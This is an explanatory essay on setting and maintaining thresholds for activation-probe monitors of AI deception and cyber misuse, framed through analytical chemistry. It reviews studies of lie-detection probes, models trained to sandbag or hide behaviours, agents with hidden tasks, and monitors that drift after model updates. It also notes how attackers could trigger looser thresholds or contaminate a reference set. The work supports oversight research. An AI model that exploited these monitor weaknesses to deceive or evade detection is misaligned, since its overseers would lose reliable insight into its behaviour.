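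The context contributes a background *b* to the probe's score, and a lie adds *s*. The model is asked whether its earlier answer was truthful, and the monitor subtracts the score for "No" from the score for "Yes". If the model lied earlier, "Yes" is another lie and scores *b* + *s*, while "No" is honest and scores *b*, so the difference is *s*. If the model told the truth, "No" is the lie, and the difference is −*s*. The background cancels because both readings share the same matrix, as they do with an internal standard, and ideally a threshold of zero works for any positive *s*. But if *s* is negative in some context, the monitor will flag the honest answers there and pass the lies.

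### A separate probe for each kind of deception

One response to poor transfer is to build several probes, as a chemist calibrates separately for each substance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses 16 pairs of instructions, each written for one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probes' AUROCs, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements in the training data.

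On each of the ten datasets, at least one targeted probe did better than the general one. On the MASK data with the reversed ranking, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On deliberate underperformance, instructions about concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. These are large improvements, but both probes would still be weak monitors. If the scores for honest and deceptive responses are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.697 corresponds to a detection rate of about 5.5% at a 1% false positive rate.

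The study's choice of the best probe for each dataset also relied on that dataset's labels, which a developer wouldn't have in advance. A fairer test in the same study used a newly generated dataset for each of the 16 types and the probe intended for that type. The intended probe beat the general one in 12 cases but ranked among the best three in only eight. Matching the probe to the type therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

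Running many probes also adds false alarms, as scoring many turns does. With 16 independent probes, each with a false positive rate of 1%, about 15% of benign cases would trigger at least one. The actual figure would be lower because many of the probes' scores are strongly correlated. A developer can measure the combined rate on benign data, then raise the thresholds until that rate is acceptable.

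### The same problem in fine-tuned detectors

A detector more flexible than a linear probe might generalise better. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project linked to Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to answer whether they had lied. The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including deliberately bad chess moves, false explanations of an answer, and agreement with a user's mistake. They then trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest.

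The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the original model. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on models that falsely denied one ability also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

These detectors read a conversation and produce an answer, whereas a probe reads activations from an unchanged model, so the study doesn't measure how well probes generalise. It does show that poor transfer isn't limited to linear classifiers or to training on lies that someone else wrote, since the models produced most of these lies themselves. Hopkins and colleagues leave open whether methods based on internal representations would do better.

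The labels are also a problem. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels when it reviewed them with access to the correct answers. If a random share ε of the labels in each class is wrong, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 1 − ε, so errors in a quarter of the labels would limit it to 0.75. The detectors reached 0.95 on the familiar types, so the revised labels there can't contain that many random errors. But a detector can learn a systematic error, such as labeling every change of answer as a lie, and score well until it is tested on lies whose labels are wrong in a different way.

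### Instructed lies as reference samples

Deception has no certified reference samples, and the closest substitute is to tell a model to lie. Smith and colleagues have doubts about such lies because the model may be playing a part or may believe what it says. They illustrate these doubts with examples from Google's Gemini models.

In one MASK scenario, the model guards a secret facility and has to hide a possible breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro added stage directions about its posture and steady voice to its reply, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been saying false things as an actor does, without expecting the audience to believe them.

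Other prompts may change the model's beliefs. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, getting Gemini to admit otherwise was hard. In MASK scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always got it to admit the truth. If Gemini really believed that it was Qwen, a probe would be wrong to flag the claim as deceptive, even though the dataset would count the flag as correct.

In Kumar's data, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive might not be deceptive, according to the online summary, because the model sometimes answered correctly after an instruction to lie. A detector that responded only to false answers couldn't separate these correct answers from honest ones. If they made up 29% of the deceptive class, its AUROC could be at most about 0.86. The probes reached 0.998, so they must have been responding at least partly to the instruction.

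Chemists have a similar worry about spiked samples. A drug that a chemist adds to minced beef may be easier to extract than a drug that a living cow has absorbed, so they also test methods on "incurred" samples, from treated animals. For a probe, the counterpart is a lie that a model tells without instructions. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't tell it to:

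| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 |

This result partly answers Smith and colleagues, because a probe trained on instructed lies keeps much of its ability to detect spontaneous ones. But testing it only on instructed lies would make it look perfect. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a drop in AUROC from 0.981 to 0.918 reduces the share of lies detected from 73% to 36% at a 1% false positive rate. The probes were worse at identifying the type of lie. After training on instructed examples, they correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The study covers one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous lies.

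### Replacing deception with something easier to verify

Another reply is to stop trying to label intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. Most of their training examples contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result, so a reader can check the label without knowing the model's intentions. They collected 163,016 examples from 28 varied sources and, using another language model as the judge, estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

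This target leaves out some deception because, as Berger (2026) argues in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, a model can mislead people without saying anything false. Smith and colleagues add that researchers still have to establish what the model believes, which is difficult when it is role-playing.

Cooney and colleagues tried to establish this directly. They trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it, and confirmed from each model's written reasoning that it knew about the behaviour. One model, for example, believed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but claimed not to know her gender when she asked. Such models are probably the closest equivalent to certified samples of lying.

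Cooney and colleagues tested probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities. These had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 0.5.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. We can't compare these figures directly with the earlier balanced accuracies, which depend on the threshold. A probe that scores every lie above every honest answer has an AUROC of 1, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5 if all the scores fall on one side of the threshold. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* notes that even choosing a threshold is difficult for specially trained models, because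 their outputs may differ in length, style or language.

The weakest AUROC was 0.63, for a model trained to do badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model probably didn't believe it had this goal when they asked. After they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The explanation is plausible, but it uses the probe's failure as a reason to question the sample. A chemist can avoid this circularity by using a sample certified by a different method. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully avoid it, because verifying a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. Their collection can contain only lies that some existing method can reveal.

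For some purposes, a developer can label harmful actions instead of deception, which avoids the question of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents perform an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden one as well. A language model labelled each step by which task it served. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But the agents pursued the hidden tasks because their instructions told them to, so these are still spiked samples.

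## One threshold on several kinds of traffic: Google's cyber-misuse probes

Requests for help with a cyberattack are easier to label than lies, so it is practical to test one monitor on many kinds of benign and harmful text. Kramár and colleagues did this in January 2026 with probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set each probe's threshold using short prompts and kept the same threshold for prompts of up to a million tokens. One probe flagged about 1% of benign short prompts and 82% of benign long ones.

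### How the study chose its thresholds

The probes read the activations for every token of the user's input, at a layer halfway through the model. The study tested them on four kinds of benign text:

- short coding prompts from ordinary traffic (33,132 of them)
- very long coding prompts (812), which average more than 900,000 tokens
- short security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017
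- harmless security conversations with several turns, modelled on attacks whose purpose emerges gradually

Judging from the reported rates, the last two sets appear to contain only 149 questions and 61 conversations. Five other sets contained attacks: short requests, similar requests inserted into long stretches of code, conversations that gradually turn malicious, short requests altered with published jailbreaks, and requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

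To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates on validation data. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on benign security text 2. But the validation data contained no benign security text and no long prompts, so the threshold depended only on

50 × (false positive rate on ordinary short prompts) + 5 × (miss rate on short attacks)

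Under this rule, raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as each percentage point cut from the false positive rate lowers the detection rate by less than ten points. Unlike Currie's critical value, the rule doesn't start from an accepted false positive rate, so the probes ended up with false positive rates between 0.1% and 1.88% even on the short test prompts. Those prompts were also a new kind of text, since they were all about coding and none of the ordinary validation prompts were.

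The error rates depend heavily on the weights. An earlier version of the rule gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the probe that the study eventually selected flags 2.01% of benign security questions instead of 6.71%, but misses 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%.

### The same threshold on different text

These are the results for six of the probes, each with a single threshold:

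| Probe | Short coding prompts flagged | Long coding prompts flagged | Security questions flagged | Security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 99.13% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 1.73% |
| 20-head maximum | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 0% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 87.88% |
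| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 7.04% | 4.92% | 1.34% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 3.03% |

The 20-head probe scores every token in 20 ways and adds up the highest score from each. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, using learned token weights. The selected probe computes such an average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest.

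The first three probes perform almost identically on short coding prompts. A developer who tested only short coding prompts couldn't know that one probe would flag most long prompts and another would miss nearly every long attack. The study trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, so the selection didn't penalise false alarms on long prompts either. Probes that take a maximum varied widely between versions, and 82% is the most extreme result in the study.

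Content matters as well as length. The moving-average probe flagged about 46 of the 61 harmless security conversations, a far higher proportion than it flagged among the million-token prompts. These conversations contain much of the vocabulary of attacks, so they are closer to an interferent than to ordinary background.

### Why averages miss and maxima over-trigger

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a short signal almost completely in a very long prompt. An attack of 90 tokens, each scoring 10 units above ordinary text, raises the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.001 units.

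A lower threshold for long prompts wouldn't help much, even though their averages also vary less. If ordinary token scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mean over 900,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.00105. The attack would shift the mean by 0.95 standard deviations, so a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch only 8% of such attacks. Real averages differ between codebases, which makes detection even harder.

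Taking a maximum preserves the short signal but gives noise more chances to cross the threshold. Suppose a monitor uses the highest score over separate ten-token windows, and the developer sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on 10,000-token prompts, which have 1,000 windows. A 900,000-token prompt has 90 times as many windows. If the windows are independent, the probability of no false alarm is 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or about 40%, so the false positive rate is about 60%.

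Real scores depart from this calculation in both directions. The selected probe flags 0.7% of short prompts, so it should flag 47% of long ones, but it flags 1.23%. The moving-average probe should flag 60% but flags 13.55%. Most of the short prompts are probably well under 10,000 tokens, which would make the gap wider. The flag rates are probably lower than calculated because high scores come in clusters. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, overlapping windows share tokens, and a codebase either contains something that looks like an attack or doesn't.

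*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) shows this clustering directly in a newer monitor, a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The paper divides each session into passages that contain one request, action or explanation. In wholly benign sessions, the probe flagged 0.80% of passages and 5.44% of sessions. The paper's other figures imply about 13 passages per benign session. If alarms were independent and sessions equally long, around 10% of sessions would have been flagged. Instead, flagged sessions averaged about two flagged passages each.

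By contrast, the 20-head probe flags 82% of long prompts, more than the 64% predicted by the calculation for independent windows. Very short prompts in the short set could explain this, but so could the sum over heads. Suppose each head gives every token an independent score with a standard deviation of 1. Going from 10,000 to 900,000 tokens raises each head's expected maximum by about 1, so the sum of 20 maxima rises by about 20. That sum has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 on the shorter prompts, so almost every long prompt would exceed the threshold. A version with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of long prompts, which fits this explanation, although differences between training runs could also have contributed.

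Because scores cluster, a developer can't build a reliable long blank by shuffling together pieces of short ones. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) found a similar problem in monitors that look for groups of accounts trying to copy a model. Reference data made by resampling individual accounts lacked the clusters and trends in real traffic, so thresholds based on it gave too many false alarms. Resampling whole weeks of traffic worked better. The equivalent for a prompt monitor is to keep each benign prompt whole.

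### Blanks and spikes of a million tokens

The long prompts in the Gemini study are well-designed blanks. Kramár and colleagues took coding questions from the short test set and added related open-source repositories before or after each question. Since the questions come from the same set, most of the difference between the false positive rates on short and long prompts must come from the added code.

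They made the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. These are spikes in a matching matrix, which test whether the probe can still recover the signal. The selected probe caught 91% of short attacks and 97% of long ones. The two sets used different harmful requests, so the higher rate doesn't mean that extra code makes attacks easier to find, but the code clearly didn't hide them.

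A detection rate on spikes means little without the false positive rate on the matching blanks. The 20-head probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long prompts without an attack, so the code alone could have triggered many of its correct alarms. The mean-pooled probe caught about 0.9% of long attacks and flagged 0.5% of long blanks. With so few alarms, these rates are indistinguishable, so the probe seems to have recovered no signal above the background.

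Nearly all the long test prompts are close to the maximum length, so they don't show where between 10,000 and 900,000 tokens a probe starts to fail. Each attack in them is also a complete request beside unrelated code. A real attacker might spread the request over many files or put the harmful purpose in the code itself. Averaging might detect those attacks better, and a ten-token window might detect them worse.

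### Separate thresholds

The simplest remedy is to use a higher threshold for longer inputs. Suppose window scores in the example with independent windows follow a bell curve. A 1% false positive rate then requires a threshold of 4.26 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 windows and 5.18 for 90,000. If an attack produces one window that scores 5.9 on average, with the same spread, the monitor catches 95% of attacks in short prompts and about 76% in long ones. Using 5.18 for all prompts would reduce detection in short ones to about 76% too.

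This remedy requires the monitor to have access to each input's length, and the developer to have enough benign inputs of each length. Kramár and colleagues set aside 202 long benign prompts for validation but didn't use them to set thresholds. If those prompts are independent, a developer could use them to certify a false positive rate of 1.5% with 95% confidence, but not 1%.

A monitor that reads a conversation as it happens can measure only the conversation's length so far. *ReAP* (2026), which describes a monitor for robot failures, uses scores from successful runs to set a threshold that changes during a task. It tries varying the threshold with the time elapsed, the fraction of the task completed, or the stage the robot has reached. Only the elapsed time has an obvious counterpart in an open-ended conversation, because nobody knows in advance when the conversation will end.

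Thresholds may also need to depend on context, such as the product a request comes from or its language, even when inputs are similar in length. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set thresholds for several monitors to flag 1% of short prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts selected with the same filters from another collection, LMSYS-Chat. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. LMSYS-Chat had more English and more prompts with redacted personal details, but the study doesn't establish which difference mattered.

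*Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) proves that, under a mild condition, each context has a threshold at which the alarm rate equals the true rate of the event. To find these thresholds, a developer would have to know how common misuse is in each context, and a monitor with the right alarm rate could still flag the wrong cases. Holding the false positive rate constant across contexts is more practical because it requires only benign examples from each one.

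In chemistry the laboratory chooses the calibration curve, but an attacker may be able to choose which threshold a monitor applies. If long prompts have a higher threshold, the attacker can add a codebase to a short request. If a security-training product has a higher threshold, the attacker can open an account on that product. The developer therefore needs to measure detection at the highest threshold an attacker can reach.

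### Better pooling and longer training data

Changing how the probe combines token scores requires no information about an input's length or context. The selected probe was trained only on short data, yet its false positive rate rose by only half a percentage point on long prompts. However, it relies on an attack leaving a strong signal in at least one run of ten tokens. The probe was also chosen partly using results from the long test set, so its measured performance there may be slightly optimistic.

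Pooling also has to suit the direction the probe has learned. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that directions fitted to the last token of a text lost up to 0.10 in AUROC when the score was the maximum over all tokens instead. In the Gemini study, an attention probe that used averages in training but maxima in use flagged 44% of long benign prompts. In chemical terms, the calibration and the measurement followed different procedures. The mismatch isn't always harmful, since a version of the selected probe that also switched to maxima flagged only 1.85%.

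Training on long inputs is the closest counterpart to matrix matching. It reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false positive rate of 1.17% on long benign prompts. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory, so the system has to keep moving them in and out. The developer also has to know roughly what long traffic will look like and have both benign and harmful examples of it.

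Probes may not need training inputs as long as the longest traffic they monitor. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on sessions of up to 221,000 tokens, half of them shorter than 19,000. Its score at each token depends on a running summary of the session so far. They tested it on 3,217 benign coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, it flagged 0.56% of them.

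Neither remedy does much to reduce false alarms on benign security questions. The selected probe still flags 6.71% of them, and the attention probe trained on long inputs flags 7.04%. The problem here is that harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues use a language model to recheck uncertain cases.

### What an average can hide

Alfano and colleagues set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies, then adjusted both together to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions. On the test sessions the overall rate was 5.44%, close to the target, but it varied greatly by source:

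| Source of benign sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The company's automated attack simulations | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 19.30% |

The figures imply that Gray Swan supplied only 57 of the 3,454 benign sessions and that the probe flagged 11 of those 57. Those 11 add just 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. Gray Swan's rate is very uncertain (standard error 8.6 points), but the overall rate would have been below 7% even if the probe had flagged all 57 sessions.

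The selected Gemini probe could produce a similar result in ordinary use. Suppose 96% of benign traffic is short coding prompts, 3% is security questions and 1% is longer security conversations. At the study's false positive rates for each type, the average would be just under 1%, but 32% of the false alarms would fall on the security users who send 4% of the prompts. Many of these users are defenders, whom a cyber-misuse monitor is not supposed to flag.

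*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a stricter requirement, that the false positive rate stay within the budget even for the worst-affected group. Even if the probe had flagged none of Gray Swan's 57 sessions, there would be two too few to certify a limit as loose as 5% for that group.

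## After a model update: re-measuring the benign scores

A threshold that suits every kind of traffic today can still fail when the developer replaces the model. The probe reads the model's activations, so a new version of the model is in effect a new instrument. The probe may score the same benign text differently, which would change the blank.

### How a laboratory notices that its blank has moved

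Reusing an old blank estimate is especially risky when the analyte is present only in traces. Currie explains that the slope then usually comes from calibrating the instrument, while the blank depends mostly on other steps, such as sampling and preparation. A laboratory can therefore calibrate its instrument perfectly and still subtract the wrong blank. Currie also defines the critical value and detection limit only for a fully specified measurement process, so a laboratory that installs a different detector has a new process and has to determine both again.

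Between such changes, laboratories keep control charts. They repeatedly measure a reference material similar to their samples, plot the mean and spread of each set of measurements, and investigate when either crosses a limit based on earlier sets. Currie advises at least four measurements per set. Suppose the limit for the mean is three standard errors, and the blank rises by 1.3 standard deviations of a single measurement. The mean of four measurements will cross the limit about a third of the time, while the mean of 25 will almost always cross it.

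The counterpart for a monitor is a fixed set of benign prompts that the developer rescores after every update. The developer doesn't need to wait for a yearly check like the EPA's, because scoring 1,000 prompts takes only one pass through the new model.

A control chart can also follow live traffic. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built one for Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Their probes read the classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that each verdict is correct. The chart tracks how often this estimate is low, using a cumulative sum: a running total that adds each excess over the normal rate, subtracts each shortfall, and can't go below zero. A small but persistent rise in the rate will eventually trigger an alarm.

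Sandoval and Topcu tested the chart by gradually adding a category of harm that was absent from the probes' training data. The chart raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories. But the new category had typically reached a rate of 11.5% when the alarm came, so the chart is better at finding large changes than rare misuse.

### Sixteen updates with the same probe and threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested monitors that were left unchanged after a model update. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the model's next version. They did this for 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, using two datasets for two of the pairs, for a total of 18 results. For each result,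 they split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it, then averaged over the splits.

In the first phase, six of the seven updates turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into one that follows instructions. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine results. The second phase had nine updates, mostly between versions or training stages of models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. These are some of the results:

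| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last stage of training | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |
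| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row shows the largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a ratio of 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) On a million benign prompts, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Yet the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 results. Shire and Kim also found that none of the results met the criteria for a stale probe from an earlier benchmark by E. Duan, which are an AUROC that falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

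The last row probably shows the more dangerous failure. A surge in false alarms is hard to overlook, but after this update the monitor raised fewer alarms and its detection rate halved. A developer who watched only the number of alarms might have taken the drop as an improvement.

The difference between the phases may come from the prompt format rather than the kind of update. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave both models plain text. In the second, the instruction-following models received prompts in their usual chat format, and three of the updates changed that format along with the model. The results also depend on which positions the probe reads. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position instead of an average over the user's message, no rate doubled and three fell by more than half.

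Harmless prompts that sound harmful can be affected even more. XSTest, a collection for finding exaggerated caution in AI systems, includes 250 safe prompts. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the probe flagged 5% of these before the update to the instruct version and 48% after it.

To see what kind of training causes the problem, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model themselves. After 100 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the false positive rate was typically off its target by a factor of 1.4. After 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the factor was 4.6. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side of the probe that represents harm. If so, making a model safer can disrupt its monitor, but this is tentative because each dataset had only one training run. The errors were largest after only 25 steps, so they did not simply grow with more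 training.

### A shift and a change of spread

A model update can raise a monitor's false positive rate fifteenfold without changing its AUROC. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and an update adds 1.3 standard deviations to every score, benign or harmful. The threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate was 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. It is now only 1.03 above the mean, so 15.2% of benign prompts exceed it. The AUROC stays the same because every score moved by the same amount.

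This closely resembles the Mistral result. With bell curves of equal width and the original AUROC of 0.917, the shift would raise the detection rate from 36% to 82%. The measured rates were 40% and 79%.

The same shift does proportionally more damage to a stricter threshold:

| Intended false positive rate | Rate after a shift of 1.3 standard deviations | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 7 times |
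| 1% | 15% | 15 times |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 37 times |

Shire and Kim found a similar pattern. The rate at least doubled in five of the 18 results with a 5% target, and in ten with a 1% target.

But most updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim therefore describe each update by two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their two-moment model moves each old score *x* to

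μ₁ + (*x* − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. It preserves the shape of the old distribution, including any long tail, so it doesn't require a bell curve.

Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. An old score of 1.6 becomes 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.42, which is above the threshold of 2.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The shift alone would have raised it to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%.

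Before the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would account for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of cases. It did so in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. Most of these were easy because the rate barely moved. In the 22 where it moved more, the model succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 41% for a model with only a shift. In the first phase, the figures were 86% and 27%, so the change in spread clearly matters.

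The two-moment model explains the change only after the update, because it needs the mean and standard deviation of the new model's scores. A developer therefore can't use it to decide in advance which updates are safe for the monitor.

### Finding the damage without new labels

Once the new model exists, the stored benign prompts are enough to estimate the new rate. Shire and Kim take the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores before and after the update, and use a bell curve to calculate what share should lie above the threshold each time. The check flags the update if that share at least doubles or falls to half or less.

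They tested it on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase, using other benign prompts to determine whether the rate had really doubled or halved. They compared it with three alternatives:

| Check | Share of damaged cases flagged | Share of other cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
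| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive to any kind of difference between two distributions, including many that barely affect the false positive rate, so it flags almost half of the harmless cases. With 1,000 scores from each model and the usual 5% significance level, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations triggers it. For a bell curve, that shift raises a 1% false positive rate only to 1.5%, and doubling the rate takes a shift of 0.27. Changes can also cancel out, so the rate stays at 1% if the mean rises by 0.5 while the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.785.

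Counting the prompts above the threshold works about as well as the bell-curve estimate and is easier to explain. Its errors come from small counts. A 1% threshold leaves about ten of 1,000 prompts above it. If the true rate has exactly doubled, the new count will average 20 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so it will fall below 20 nearly half the time. More stored prompts would help with these borderline cases.

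Comparing the two models' activations directly is much less informative. On a common similarity measure, where 1 means identical, the two Llama base models scored at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false positive rate had more than tripled. The measure doesn't use the probe or the threshold, so it can't distinguish a harmless change from one along the probe's direction.

### What each repair restores

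Shire and Kim tried four kinds of repair on the nine results from the first phase. None of them required new labels:

| Repair | False positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold on stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Re-standardise inputs, using half harmful and half benign prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Re-standardise inputs, using traffic that is 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |
| Realign activations with a regression | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine |
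| Realign activations with a rotation | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in six of nine |
| Keep the threshold's rank in traffic that stays 1% harmful | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, when the harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |

Re-setting the threshold is the simplest option. The developer scores the stored prompts with the new model and chooses a new threshold from those scores, leaving the probe unchanged. The figures of 0.98 to 1.02 are averages, and a single re-set with 1,000 prompts typically misses the 1% target by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1% should set the threshold at the fifth highest score instead of the tenth.

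This repair may not restore the old detection rate. On one dataset, the Mistral probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the threshold was re-set. On the other, detection fell from 71% to 63%. For the other updates, detection stayed about the same or improved. To find out how detection has changed, the developer has to score some stored harmful prompts too. The benign prompts also have to come from the same population as those used to set the original threshold.

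The probe standardises its inputs by subtracting a mean from each number in the activation vector and dividing by a standard deviation, both estimated from training data that was half harmful and half benign. Re-standardising means estimating these values again on the new model. This works fairly well with the same mixture, but with ordinary traffic it was worse than keeping the old values in eight of the nine results.

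For example, suppose benign training prompts average −1.5 on the probe's score and harmful ones average +1.5, so the overall mean is 0. If the developer recentres on traffic that is almost entirely benign, every score rises by nearly 1.5, which moves the benign average to about 0. With a standard deviation of 1, that would turn a 1% false positive rate into about 20%. As with any mean subtraction, the result depends on which texts the developer averages.

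In realignment, the developer runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Both kinds of map kept the ranking intact by Duan's criteria, but the unrepaired probe had also kept it intact. Neither kind reliably restored the false positive rate. Realignment may still be useful for updates that do damage the ranking. According to Shire and Kim, it repaired all 111 stale cases in a targeted test in Duan's benchmark. The developer would still need to measure the false positive rate afterwards.

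The last repair uses unlabelled traffic instead of stored prompts. It sets the new threshold at the same rank among the new scores as the old threshold had among the old ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and before the update the monitor flags four of them and ten of the 990 benign prompts. That puts 14 prompts above the threshold, so the repair will always leave about 14 prompts per 1,000 above it, whether they are harmful or benign.

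If the number of harmful prompts grows to 50, they take up most of the 14 places, because they score higher than most benign ones. This pushes the threshold up, so the monitor catches a smaller share of them. In Shire and Kim's tests on one dataset, detection fell to between 20% and 23%, or about 11 of the 50. With 250 harmful prompts per 1,000, it fell to 5% or less.

### When the reference contains the behaviour

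Chemists need to know where the contamination in a blank comes from. If a reagent contains a trace of the drug, the same trace enters every sample, and subtracting the blank removes it correctly. But suppose the blank is urine that was thought to be drug-free and actually contains 2 micrograms of the drug. Subtracting it will make a patient's sample with 5 micrograms appear to contain 3, and a sample with 1.5 appear to contain none.

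Undetected misuse in a monitor's benign reference has the same effect, because it raises the threshold. Someone could also contaminate a reference deliberately, so developers should control who can change it.

Sometimes a developer has good reason to add a harmful category to the reference. Sandoval and Topcu do so after their chart raises an alarm and they have retrained the probes to handle the new category. They first check the retrained probes on labelled examples that they didn't use for training, because otherwise updating the reference would silence the alarm whether or not the repair had worked. The repair met their standard in 79 of 100 episodes within a fixed labelling budget. They then add the category at the rate it had when the alarm went off, so the chart doesn't keep raising alarms about a problem they have already fixed.

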